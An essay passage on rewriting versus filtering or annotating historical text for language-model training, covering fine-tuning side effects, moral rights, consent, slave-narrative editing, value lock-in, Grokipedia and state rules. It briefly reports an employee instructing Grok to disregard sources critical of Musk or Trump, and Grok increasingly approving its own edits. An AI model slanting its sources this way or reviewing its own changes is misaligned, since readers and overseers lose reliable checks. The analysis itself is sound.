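Small details in training text can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues taught a model outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations that weren't about birds.

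The likely explanation is that old bird names appear mostly in old books, so a model that has to produce them does best by imitating a person of that time. This should worry people who want to leave old text as written, since a little of it in the wrong part of the training data might make a chatbot adopt the character and attitudes of that period. However, Betley and colleagues used fine-tuning, where a small set of similar examples can dominate. In pretraining, old books are mixed with billions of modern pages, and the model can reduce its prediction errors by learning both styles.

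The result is also a problem for supporters of rewriting. The Pleias rewriter keeps the style and word choice of 1887 but removes the contempt. If the model has learned from other texts that people who write in this style despise the Irish, the old spelling and vocabulary could still trigger that attitude. Modernising the style would break that link, but it would also remove the evidence of how people wrote.

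Developers can't rely on reading the text to foresee such effects. Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Machine learning researchers asked to predict the change for 64 of them were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. The team had searched for surprising datasets, so the effects of most training text are surely easier to predict. Still, a developer who wants to know what rewritten newspapers do to a model will have to train one on them and test it.

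### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares models trained on original historical text with models trained on rewritten text, and tests them for both prejudice and knowledge of history. The experiment would not be hard to run, and most of what it needs already exists.

An experiment could start from a corpus like the one Luo and colleagues used, which ends in 1913, so that modern histories would not mask the effects of rewriting. Researchers would mark the worst 5% of passages and prepare six copies of the corpus for training. The published Pleias thresholds would change too few passages for any difference to show.

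| Training copy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Every passage as printed | The starting point |
| Worst passages removed | Filtering |
| The same number of random passages removed | The effect of having less text |
| Worst passages rewritten | Rewriting |
| The same number of harmless passages rewritten | The rewriter's own style and habits |
| Date and source in front of every passage | Annotation |

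Without the fifth copy, researchers could not tell whether a model improved because the rewriting removed prejudice or because it added fluent modern prose, which might change the model's answers by itself. Gisler and colleagues used a neutral paraphraser for the same reason.

Each model would need several tests. To test for prejudice, the researchers could measure the probability of an insult after "The Irish are" and compare the jobs the model suggests for Doyle and for Harlan, since indirect associations often remain when direct ones weaken. To test general history, they could use Luo and colleagues' descriptions of events up to 1913. They should also write questions about the passages to be altered, such as who pulled two children from the river, before anyone changes the text.

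That last test matters because the main advantage of rewriting over filtering is that it keeps facts. Models seldom learn a fact from a single mention, so a fact that appears only in one hateful article might be lost whether the developer rewrites the article or removes it. The researchers could repeat some passages 10 or 100 times to see when rewriting starts to help.

Testing what a model has learned about past attitudes is harder. The questions could follow the example of *Chronologic*, which asks for answers from a particular kind of writer, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". *Chronologic* also raises a concern about casual users who ask a chatbot what Victorians thought and have no way to check the answer. For the rewriting experiment, the researchers could keep some original newspapers out of training and measure how well each model predicts them, including the hostile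 passages.

The most informative comparison would be between the probability a model gives to an insult after "The Irish are" when the prompt identifies an 1880s newspaper and the probability it gives when the prompt has no date. In the earlier invented example, newspapers of that decade followed the phrase with an insult 30% of the time, so a good model would give a figure near 30% in the first case and a very low one in the second. Rewriting will probably lower both figures. Annotation might separate them, although a model trained only on old text would also need some modern text to learn the contrast.

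Nadkarni and colleagues found that identical training runs gave different results, so each version would need about five runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 80 hours on one high-end chip. Thirty runs would take about 2,500 chip-hours, which a university department could afford. A model of this size would answer many history questions badly whichever version it was trained on, so anyone who found a clear difference should repeat the two or three most important versions with a larger model.

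## Whose consent a change needs

A developer can write a new document with the corrected kidney equation without asking anyone because, unlike rewriting an old text, it changes nobody's words. For the item about Doyle, the people with some claim to be asked are the reporter, whoever inherited the newspaper's rights, Doyle himself and Irish families in Boston today. The reporter and Doyle are dead, and newspapers in 1887 seldom printed their reporters' names.

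### What the law gives authors

Copyright mainly protects an author's income. Many countries also recognise moral rights, which protect the author's link to the work and which the author keeps after selling the copyright. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty first signed in 1886, sets the international minimum. Authors may claim authorship of their work and object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" that would harm their honour or reputation. Lawyers call the right to object the right of integrity.

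A 1948 version of the treaty, held by the National Library of New Zealand, guaranteed these rights only "during his lifetime" and left the period after the author's death to national law. The current text protects them at least until the copyright expires, which is normally no earlier than 50 years after the author's death. A country whose law did not protect all of these rights after death when it joined may let some of them end when the author dies.

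| Country | How long the right of integrity lasts for written work |
|---|---|
| France | For ever |
| Germany | 70 years after the author's death |
| United Kingdom | As long as the copyright, but authors who died before August 1989 have no such right |
| United States | No general right; a 1990 law covers only some visual art |

Bambauer and Woods (2026), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, predict that bills in Congress to give artists control over the attribution and integrity of their work will almost certainly fail, because US intellectual property law is so hostile to moral rights.

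A Boston reporter of 1887 therefore has no claim in Boston or London. But Pleias is French, and so are many of the newspapers in Common Corpus, so the heirs of a Paris columnist from the same year could in principle object today. They might not win, since in 2008 a Paris court rejected an attempt by a descendant of Victor Hugo to stop two sequels to *Les Misérables*. But those sequels were published under their own author's name, while a rewritten column would still carry the columnist's.

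The treaty also excludes "news of the day" and bare items of press information, so it probably does not protect the facts of Doyle's rescue. The reporter's own phrasing, including the sneer, has the best claim to protection.

It is less certain whether an unpublished training copy could breach the right. A file that nobody reads doesn't harm the author's reputation, and British law requires someone to publish, perform or communicate the altered text. A claim is easier to imagine in France, where the author doesn't have to prove damage to reputation. Wolters Kluwer's *The (forgotten) moral rights in the age of AI*, a post on a legal blog, concludes that in Australia an author whose work went into training data without a credit could easily show a breach of the right to attribution. Harm to reputation would be hard to prove, though a court might accept harm to the author's own sense of honour,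 and a defence of "reasonable use" would probably defeat the claim anyway. The post deals with works that developers copy unchanged, and a developer who also altered the words would have a weaker defence.

A training copy can become public in two ways. The developer may publish the corpus, as Pleias does, or the model may repeat a rewritten sentence and credit it to the original author. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a version of the work.

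Article 6bis is a poor fit for this kind of rewriting even when it applies, because most rewrites make the author look better. If a rewriter turns the call to burn the Irish out of the ward into a plea for tolerance, most people today will think better of the writer. The writer would object to being credited with opinions they despised.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to anything that happens after we die, including someone rewriting an editorial we wrote.

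George Pitcher disagrees in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984). Pitcher accepts that nobody can wrong a corpse, but argues that later events can wrong the person who was once alive. He uses an example to show that this doesn't require a cause to work backwards in time. If the world were destroyed under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, even though the destruction hadn't caused any change in him. In the same way, a betrayal in 2026 makes it true that the writer of 1887 was someone whom others would betray.

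Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) describes harm as a setback to a person's interests. A slander can ruin your reputation among people whose good opinion you value, and Feinberg thinks it harms you even if you never hear of it. If people can be harmed without knowing it, some of their interests can survive their death.

Ernest Partridge, in "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), replies that only someone to whom things matter can have interests, and nothing matters to the dead. He argues that we should still keep our promises to them, because living people need to trust that others will respect their wishes after they die. Joan Callahan's "On Harming the Dead" (1987) also explains our sense that the dead can be wronged without treating them as victims, by pointing to living heirs and to values we would want to uphold anyway.

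Partridge's view doesn't easily account for secret betrayals, because a betrayal nobody discovers weakens nobody's trust. A silent edit to one obscure editorial in a private training copy is very unlikely to be discovered. But developers publish papers about their methods, and a living novelist who reads one has reason to wonder what later models will attribute to her.

On Feinberg's view, the editorial's author had an interest in turning Boston against the Irish. Nobody is obliged to further that interest, so a developer can ethically leave the editorial out. But the author also had an interest in not having strangers speak in their name, which is not hateful. Filtering out the editorial therefore respects the author's interests better than reversing its message.

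Doyle also had a reputation, and if the dead can be harmed, a chatbot that repeats "a drunkard" as fact harms him. His claim is stronger than the reporter's because he never chose to be in the newspaper. A note saying that the remark is false helps Doyle without changing the reporter's words.

### Three edited books

Henrietta Bowdler cut passages from twenty of Shakespeare's plays for *The Family Shakspeare*, which appeared anonymously in 1807. Her brother Thomas put his name to a fuller edition in 1818. That edition replaced some words, such as "God" with "Heaven", and removed the prostitute Doll Tearsheet from *Henry IV, Part 2*, although its title page stated that nothing was added and that the only omissions were of what "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". Thomas Bowdler gave up on making *Othello* decent and suggested moving it from the parlour to a private cabinet.

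Nobody alive could consent to changes on Shakespeare's behalf. Buyers of an expurgated edition knew from the title roughly what they were getting, and they could easily find complete editions, but they couldn't see where the cuts fell. Similarly, if a corpus's documentation mentions "rewriting for toxicity", its users know roughly what kind of changes were made, but not where.

In 2011 NewSouth Books, an Alabama publisher, released an edition of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in which the scholar Alan Gribben had replaced a racial slur with "slave" more than 200 times. The copyright had expired, so Gribben needed no permission. Mark Twain would surely have refused permission. He once told a friend that he had telegraphed orders to shoot a proofreader who improved his punctuation. Gribben explained the change in an introduction and argued that schools were dropping the book because of the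 word. Anyone who disliked the result could buy another edition cheaply.

The disclosure was good, but the substitute was inaccurate, because "slave" describes a legal status and the slur expresses contempt. Huck's father rages about a free Black professor from Ohio, and a program that made the same swap everywhere would call that professor a slave. The slur is also part of how Huck, the narrator, speaks, since he grew up among people who use it. Without it, he seems to have escaped more of his upbringing than Twain intended.

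Roald Dahl's books are still in copyright, so the owner's agreement matters. Article 12 of the Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise alterations, and that right passes to whoever inherits or buys it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) treats copies of protected works made for training as reproductions that also need permission unless an exception applies. The European Union's exceptions for text and data mining allow copying for analysis unless the owner opts out, but it is much less clear that they allow a developer to change the text.

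In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the publisher Puffin had made hundreds of changes to Roald Dahl's children's books. Augustus Gloop went from "enormously fat" to "enormous", and the Oompa-Loompas from "small men" to "small people". The company that owned the rights had agreed to the changes, but readers were angry because the new text had replaced the old one under the same titles, with only a short notice on the copyright page. E-books that some people had already bought reportedly changed too. Within days Penguin, Puffin's parent company, announced that it would also keep 17 of the books in print with the earlier wording.

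The owner's consent made the edits lawful, but it was little evidence of what Dahl wanted. Dahl had revised the Oompa-Loompas himself in the early 1970s, after critics objected that he had made them African pygmies. Yet he reportedly told the painter Francis Bacon in 1982 that his publishers must not change a single comma after his death. His decision to revise his own work does not show that he would have consented to a publisher's changes.

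Keeping both versions in print gave book buyers a choice. People who use a chatbot are more like the owners of those e-books, because somebody else decides which text they get. Chatbot users would have a similar choice only if a developer trained a model on each version and labelled the models.

### Witnesses whose words others wrote down

Unlike Shakespeare, Twain and Dahl, who wrote their own books, many people appear in old documents only in someone else's words. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, which gave work to unemployed American writers, interviewed more than 2,000 formerly enslaved people. These were about 2% of the formerly enslaved people still alive, according to Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives*.

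The project's 1937 instructions, printed in the Work Projects Administration's *Slave Narratives* (1941), told interviewers to record memories as nearly as possible in the speaker's own words and to censor nothing. They recommended a second visit to collect more memories, but did not tell interviewers to read the text back or get the speaker's approval.

In June 1937 Sterling Brown, a Black poet, Howard University professor and one of the project's national editors, also advised removing slurs and phrases such as "a comical little old black woman" from the interviewers' own prose. He wanted slurs to stay if the formerly enslaved person had used them. This rule is better than most instructions for language models because it depends on who is speaking.

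Brown and the folklore editor John Lomax also wanted the speech to be easy to read, and each circulated a list of spellings to avoid. Both lists included "wuz" for "was". Tilton (2019), in *Race and Place*, counted dialect spellings across the collection and found that "wuz" was the most common. White interviewers used roughly 11 to 12.5 dialect spellings per thousand words, and Black interviewers used between 2.5 and 5. They interviewed different people, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in speech, but probably not much. "Wuz" sounds the same as "was", so the spelling adds no information about pronunciation and only makes the speaker look uneducated.

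Tilton also found that standard spellings flattened regional differences into one supposed Black dialect. The Library of Congress' *A Note on the Language of the Narratives* notes that white writers had stereotyped Black speech since at least the early nineteenth century, and that interviewers couldn't avoid the influence of those portrayals. Martin Jackson of San Antonio spoke to a Black graduate student in 1935 and to a white federal interviewer in 1937. *A Quest for the Truth* (Early, 2023) describes the first account as plain and the second as a caricature of a near-mythical old man. Even the second interviewer noted, apparently as a curiosity, that Jackson used "almost no dialect".

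Editors also removed violence. In *Oral History of Slavery*, Doggett compared two copies of the testimony of Pet Franks from Mississippi. The copy in the state archive includes Franks's memory of meeting a man with an iron halter on his hands and a bell strung between them. The man had said he would be glad if the Yankees won, and for this his owner had beaten him and nailed his hands and feet to a board for two days. The copy in Washington leaves this memory out.

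Charlie Moses, also from Mississippi, described his owner's violence in detail in two interviews. Severs, in *Charlie Moses*, found that the official version toned down his account and added a sentence presenting this owner as an exception. Hampton, in *‘Lawdy! I was sho’ happy when I was a slave!’*, reports heavy-handed editing of the Mississippi interviews at state and federal level. Most of what editors deleted in Texas went against white ideas about how Black and white people should behave towards each other, according to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*.

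A language model instructed to remove disturbing content might well delete the man with the bell too. The aim of that deletion would be to spare readers, whereas the Mississippi editors were probably protecting the reputation of slaveholders. Franks's evidence would be lost either way, and anyone who had only the edited text could not tell which had happened.

Much of the distortion happened before anyone edited the text. The same Library of Congress essay cites Paul Escott's comparison of what people told Black and white interviewers. His comparison also drew on earlier interviews from Fisk University.

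| What the formerly enslaved person said | To white interviewers | To Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The food was good | 72% | 46% |
| Unfavourable view of the former owner | 26% | 39% |

Some interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. The Activist History Review (2020) notes that Ben Leitner of South Carolina had known his interviewer since childhood. Readers need to know this before they believe a cheerful account. In 1998, members of a group for descendants of Confederate veterans taught a college course in North Carolina that used the interviews to claim that 70% of enslaved people had been satisfied with their lives.

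Even Brown's rule has a drawback here. The Activist History Review describes each interview as having two authors, and says editors often removed the interviewers' comments, which made the speaker seem to talk directly to the reader. An interviewer who calls a woman "comical" probably did not listen to her carefully. If an editor removes the insult out of respect for her, the interview looks more reliable than it is. Brown's advice made sense for a book meant for the general public in 1937, but a training copy should keep the interviewer's prejudice and label it.

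A developer might also want to turn the false dialect into standard English. That would remove a stereotype, but in most cases nobody knows how the person spoke, so the new wording would be a third invention. Not Even Past, a history site, advises readers to compare every surviving version. The interview with Jack and Rosa Maddox of Texas exists in a 17-page version and a 7-page version. A corpus could include both, each with the names of the interviewer and editors where the archive has them.

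### When a community can answer

Pet Franks can't approve a new version, but descendants sometimes can. Indigenous peoples have developed the clearest rules for this, after generations in which outsiders recorded their ceremonies, languages and bodies and kept the results. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which apply to data about Indigenous peoples, their lands and their cultures:

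- Collective benefit: the people whom the data concerns should gain from its use.
- Authority to control: they should decide who uses it and how, through their own institutions.
- Responsibility: those who use it should be able to show how their work supports the community, including its languages and skills.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including uses that nobody planned when they collected the data.

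The principles supplement an earlier set called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scan of a public domain book about a tribe's ceremonies can meet every FAIR requirement even if the tribe never wanted outsiders to see them.

Communities that do get a say have mostly asked for restrictions or labels. The Warumungu people of central Australia helped design Mukurtu, archive software that can limit access by family, gender or whether a person in a photograph has died. The Passamaquoddy of Maine worked with the Library of Congress on wax cylinder recordings that an anthropologist made in 1890. The recordings are unchanged, but the catalogue now carries labels in which the tribe explains how to credit the songs and asks people not to use them commercially. In training-data terms, Mukurtu's limits are a kind of filtering and the Passamaquoddy labels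 are annotation.

A developer who scrapes the audio or a transcript without the catalogue page loses those labels. Timing matters even more, because an archive can close a file the day a community asks, but a developer can't reliably remove a text from a model that has learned from it. The community therefore has very little "authority to control" its material unless the developer asks for consent before pretraining.

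CARE is not law, and anyone can still legally copy public domain material even if a community objects. CARE also works best for peoples with recognised institutions that can give or refuse consent. Irish Bostonians have no council that could approve a new version of the Doyle item, and two historical societies might give opposite answers. The people in the Federal Writers' Project interviews have at least hundreds of thousands of descendants, many of whom don't know of the connection.

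Not every descendant should have a veto either. A slaveholder's great-grandchildren might want Phibba's scars removed from the advertisement, and the public's right to know about grave abuses is a good reason to refuse them. A request to keep a sacred song private deserves much more weight, because it protects the people who were recorded and does not hide a crime.

### What a developer owes when nobody can answer

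For most old text, no one can give consent. The author is often anonymous, the newspaper may have closed a century ago, and the people in the story may have left no traceable family. Developers could never change such text if they needed permission, but on most accounts, including Partridge's, they don't need it. They still have duties to readers, and to the dead if Pitcher and Feinberg are right.

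A rewritten passage has a new author, so the first duty is to attribute it to that author instead of the original one. A label such as "Llama 3.1 wrote this in 2026 from an unsigned Boston newspaper item of 1887" is accurate, and it should appear in the training text so that the model can learn from it. Publishers who quietly update a living author's name on a paper do so at that author's request, but no reporter from 1887 has asked for a quiet change.

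Disclosure means showing where a text has changed and why. The Historic New Orleans Collection kept the offensive language in its exhibition of Federal Writers' Project interviews and explained to visitors why it had done so. In 2020, archivists at UNC Libraries replaced slurs in the titles in an online guide to the project's life histories with "[racist slur]" and added a note about the change. They did not alter the documents.

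That marker is a good model for a training copy. "Doyle, a [insult removed] Irishman" hides the word "shiftless", but it keeps the fact that the newspaper insulted him and doesn't attribute a new opinion to the reporter. A model trained on many such markers would probably write them in its own answers, which is a minor drawback and arguably an honest result of the editing. The method only works for words and short phrases. If a whole editorial is hateful, the marker would replace nearly all of it, which amounts to filtering it out.

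Reversibility is the hardest of the three to provide. Keeping the original file, with a link from each altered passage, lets anyone restore the training copy, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the altered text. If Doyle's great-granddaughter asks in 2030 to have the insult put back because it shows what he lived with, the developer can correct the file that day, but users will see no difference until someone trains another model on it.

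## Whose norms decide the correction

The developer removed "shiftless" from the 1887 newspaper text because it was an unfair slur. Doyle's great-granddaughter might ask the developer to restore it because its absence hides how Boston treated her family. Both could claim to be correcting the text, but each would be applying a present-day norm to it, and people in 2150 may think both were wrong.

### The symmetry argument

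The main argument against correcting old text by today's norms has five steps.

1. People in most periods have thought their own moral norms sound and some earlier ones mistaken.
2. A corrector in 1900 who applied the norms of the time would have removed writing that we now value.
3. That corrector felt about as certain as we do, and couldn't tell which convictions of the time would last.
4. We have no guarantee that ours is the first period without serious moral mistakes.
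5. We should therefore expect some of our corrections to remove things that later people will value, and we can't say in advance which ones.

The second step is easy to support. In 1882 a Boston prosecutor demanded that passages he considered obscene be cut from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. Whitman refused, and the publisher dropped the book. Around 1900, leading white historians described Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Black men first voted and held office across the South, as a corrupt mistake. A corrector who agreed with them might well have toned down John Mercer Langston's claim that opponents stole votes. The Pleias rewriter made that change more than a century later, for a different reason.

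Evan Williams defends something like the fourth step in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015). He argues that nearly all past societies did serious wrong without recognising it, and that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it is unlikely to avoid them all. The second argument also applies to rewriters. If a rewriter applies 20 norms, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Real norms aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how it can be reasonable to trust each norm without being reasonable to trust the whole set.

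The argument doesn't show that any particular correction is mistaken. Doctors treat patients by the best current evidence even though they know medicine will change, but they don't alter the previous doctor's notes.

### Is some moral change progress?

One reply is that the argument treats all certainty as equally justified. We have reasons to reject the idea that Irish people are born drunkards, while a corrector in 1900 who believed it had only bad evidence and habit. Anyone who had asked Irish Bostonians would have heard the objections. Defenders of slavery likewise relied on false claims about enslaved people and ignored what those people said. We can justify these changes in attitude as progress, and the mere possibility of future disagreement is a poor reason to doubt that.

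This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all moral norms are equally doubtful. It is less helpful to someone running a rewriter, which applies many norms at once, including some that nobody chose. The Pleias rewriter removed the mention of race from a report on Southern labour, although nobody at Pleias had decided that it should. Any hidden traits the rewriter passes on would have no justification at all.

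Moral progress has also depended on unaltered documents. For *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist Theodore Weld and the sisters Angelina and Sarah Grimké collected notices from Southern newspapers in which owners described the scars and brands of people who had escaped. The notices were persuasive because slaveholders had written them. If an editor had kindly removed the descriptions of scars, as a rewriter might in the invented advertisement for Phibba, the abolitionists would have lost some of their best evidence.

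Another reply is that selecting data already applies norms, as Rogers argues. That is true, so the symmetry argument counts against filtering as well as rewriting. Someone who filtered a corpus by the standards of 1900 would have removed Whitman altogether. But omissions are easier to detect than alterations. A researcher can discover that *Leaves of Grass* is missing by checking a list of titles against a library catalogue, but would have to compare the words of every poem to find an altered line.

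### Judging the past

Some people object to correction because they think we shouldn't judge 1887 by present standards at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a limited version of this view, the "relativism of distance", in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that calling a whole way of life right or wrong has a point only when we could really adopt it, and we couldn't adopt the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. He allowed that judgements about justice might be an exception.

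Boston in 1887 is probably too close to our own society for this to apply. It had elections, a competitive press and Irish citizens who objected to prejudice in terms we still use.

Miranda Fricker rejects the relativism of distance in "The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance" (2010) and proposes relativism about blame. She argues that we can judge that people in the past acted wrongly, but shouldn't blame them if they were only following the moral thinking of their day. She suggests that disappointment is often a better response. The reporter who sneered at Doyle might still deserve blame, since Boston had a well-known Irish weekly, the *Pilot*, and it was easy to find out what Irish readers thought.

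Neither philosopher's view supports rewriting, because readers need to know what the reporter wrote whether they want to blame him, excuse him or suspend judgement. Fricker's distinction is more useful to annotators, who can say that the remark was false and unjust without implying that the reporter was unusually wicked for 1887.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in happens when the values of one period become fixed and hard to correct later. William MacAskill, who discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks we should keep our options open because we have probably not yet found the right values.

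Rewriting could contribute to lock-in through a feedback loop. A model is trained on old texts rewritten so that the people who wrote them seem to agree with us. People who ask it about history conclude that moral views have hardly changed, and some of what they write enters the next training corpus. A few rewritten editorials would have little effect on a large general model. But old texts are a poor place to start removing disagreement, because they are where its training data includes the most people who disagreed with us.

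In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use historical text to counter lock-in. They worry that chatbots absorb today's moral blind spots and reinforce them in users, and they want models to learn how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and newspapers, and sorted it by century. They then further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of nine centuries.

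To compare the models' values, the team asked them 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and world views and reduced the answers to 19 numbers per model. The cosine similarity between two models' numbers measures how close their values are. The team set three tasks. In the first, an AI system has to keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to get close to the values of later centuries before seeing them. The third simulates lock-in by having the AI learn from the human stand-in while the stand-in also trains on the AI's output.

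One approach simply follows each century's preferences. Another assumes that the latest change will continue at the same rate, so that

next = latest + (latest − previous).

The table gives the best scores for each approach with one common training method, called DPO. The second approach looked two centuries ahead.

| Task | Perfect score | Follow current values | Extrapolate the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
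| Keep up with changing values | 8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Anticipate later values | 45 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Influence each other | 45 | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than following current values on the task designed for prediction, and better only on the task where the AI and the human stand-in influenced each other. With another training method, following current values scored 38.6 on that second task, nearly closing the gap. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and found that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values and that the texts lacked cultural diversity. So the experiment doesn't show that an AI can predict moral progress.

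The formula helps explain what rewriting would destroy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of eighteenth-century passages about married women's property say it rightly belongs to the husband, and 60% of nineteenth-century passages do. The formula predicts 60 + (60 − 90) = 30% for the twentieth century. Now suppose a corrector in 1900 had rewritten the older passages to match the newer ones. Both centuries would be at 60%, and the formula would predict 60 + (60 − 60) = 60%. The texts would give a model trained on them no evidence that attitudes had ever changed, and so no basis for predicting further change.

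The team had altered its own texts too. Simple rules first removed about 15% of the characters, mostly clutter. Mistral-7B, a small language model, then processed the texts in pieces, with instructions to stay close to the original while fixing scanning errors, deleting modern editors' notes and translating old English and foreign languages into modern English. It was meant to skip pieces without serious problems, but the last line of the instructions is garbled and, read literally, means that the model should skip pieces that might need cleaning.

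Translation can alter a text's moral vocabulary, even though nobody asked Mistral to make the texts less prejudiced. The medieval word "villein" meant an unfree tenant, and a translator could turn it into "peasant", which hides the lack of freedom, or even into "villain". A project that studies how values changed over eight centuries should avoid passing its oldest evidence through a model from the 2020s, or at least publish the text as it was before translation so others can compare the two versions.

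### What the National Archives official said

Supporters of rewriting mostly want to remove racism and sexism, and their critics often accuse them of having political motives. In April 2023, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie said that the chief innovation officer of the US National Archives had talked about using AI to "rewrite history" and eliminate "inherent bias" in existing records. *In AI We Trust* (2023), a blog's repost of a technology news article, paired his claim with a passage from George Orwell's *1984*. The New York Sun's *National Archives Suggests Artificial Intelligence Could Erase ‘Inherent Bias’* reported that the government wanted to "remove or rewrite certain aspects of American history".

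In the speech behind the story, the National Archives' *Welcome Remarks for Virginia Tech/NARA Artificial Intelligence Conference*, the speaker calls many federal records inherently biased because people of one race and sex, who held power, created most of them. The speaker says staff must therefore consider how to "recognize and mitigate this bias as we provide access", but does not propose rewriting the records. The rest of the speech is about digitising records, describing them well and making them easy to find. This is much closer to the reparative description that museums and archives already do, which leaves the documents unchanged.

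The speaker was almost certainly David Ferriero, then head of the agency. The speaker mentions creating a task force on racism after staff discussions the previous summer, and Price (2021), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Recommendations From Internal Task Force on Racism*, links that task force to Ferriero. But Massie named a different official, the Sun referred to a woman, and the sentence that circulated in 2023 omits the words about race and sex, so a colleague may have given a shorter version on another occasion.

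The critics misread the speech, but the phrase "mitigate this bias" is vague enough to make people suspicious. Adding a one-sentence promise never to alter a record would have prevented most of the trouble.

### Musk's plan and Grokipedia

Two years later, in a post that VentureBeat dates to 21 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan much like the one Massie had described. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he wanted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain the model on the result. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data learn "far too much garbage", and he asked users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

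In September he described how Grok would decide which parts of a page were true, partly true, false or missing, and then rewrite the page (Fortune, 2025). He used Wikipedia as an example, but Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying that this "applies to books, PDFs, websites, every form of information", which would include a scanned newspaper from 1887.

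xAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much rewritten text later versions of Grok learned from. They can examine Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact found that many entries were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia and that the parts that differed were often poorly sourced.

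*What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as English Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are reliable. Grokipedia cites the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, a trivial share of its citations, while Wikipedia never cites it. An earlier study discussed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that both encyclopedias mostly framed politics in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The average difference is smaller than the publicity on either side suggests.

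*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Grok mostly kept the same people and events, and the same relationships between them, but used more moralising and conflict-related language. The Pleias rewriter instead softened evaluative words, changing "stole" to "mishandled". In both cases, checking only for the original names and events would reveal little wrong.

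Whoever corrects the texts may also have a stake in the result. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI reversed the change and called it unauthorised. Users could discover it because it was in the chatbot's written instructions, but a similar change to billions of words of training text would be much harder to find.

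### What governments want corrected

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. These models must "prioritize historical accuracy", and developers must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's example of the problem is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in generated images.

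People who want to leave old text as written might welcome this, since a model trained on the rewritten Langston column would have learned something inaccurate. But the order also counts systemic racism as part of DEI. A note on the invented police-court column might explain the many Irish names by heavier policing of Irish wards. The note could be true, and an official could still call it ideological. A government can therefore demand accuracy about history while discouraging some accurate explanations of it. The order regulates answers, not training text, so it neither requires nor forbids rewriting.

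China's rules apply to the training data itself. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for them to sample each source before collecting data from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. That category includes material that damages the country's image. A collection of memoirs would be rejected entirely if 6% of its text was unacceptable.

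The Chinese Communist Party uses the term "historical nihilism" for accounts of the past that undermine its own, such as those that question stories about revolutionary heroes. In 2021 the internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting such accounts, and a new criminal offence of insulting heroes and martyrs came into force with a maximum sentence of three years. A cautious developer would leave a frank memoir of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward out of its training data without being ordered to. Filtering alone can enforce an official history, so a rule that bans rewriting but allows filtering offers little protection from a government.

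Article 10 of the EU AI Act adds another standard by requiring developers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to discrimination. A company that sells one model in Washington, Beijing and Brussels therefore faces three standards for what to correct. It could leave the old texts unaltered and adjust the model for each market after pretraining. This is more practical than pretraining three models, but corrections made after pretraining are easier to undo.

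### Logs, rival versions and originals

People who disagree this much need safeguards that work even if they distrust whoever makes the corrections. A published log of edits is an obvious choice, and Grokipedia has one. Readers can suggest changes, Grok reviews them, and each article lists the decisions. But CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok increasingly proposes changes as well as approving them.

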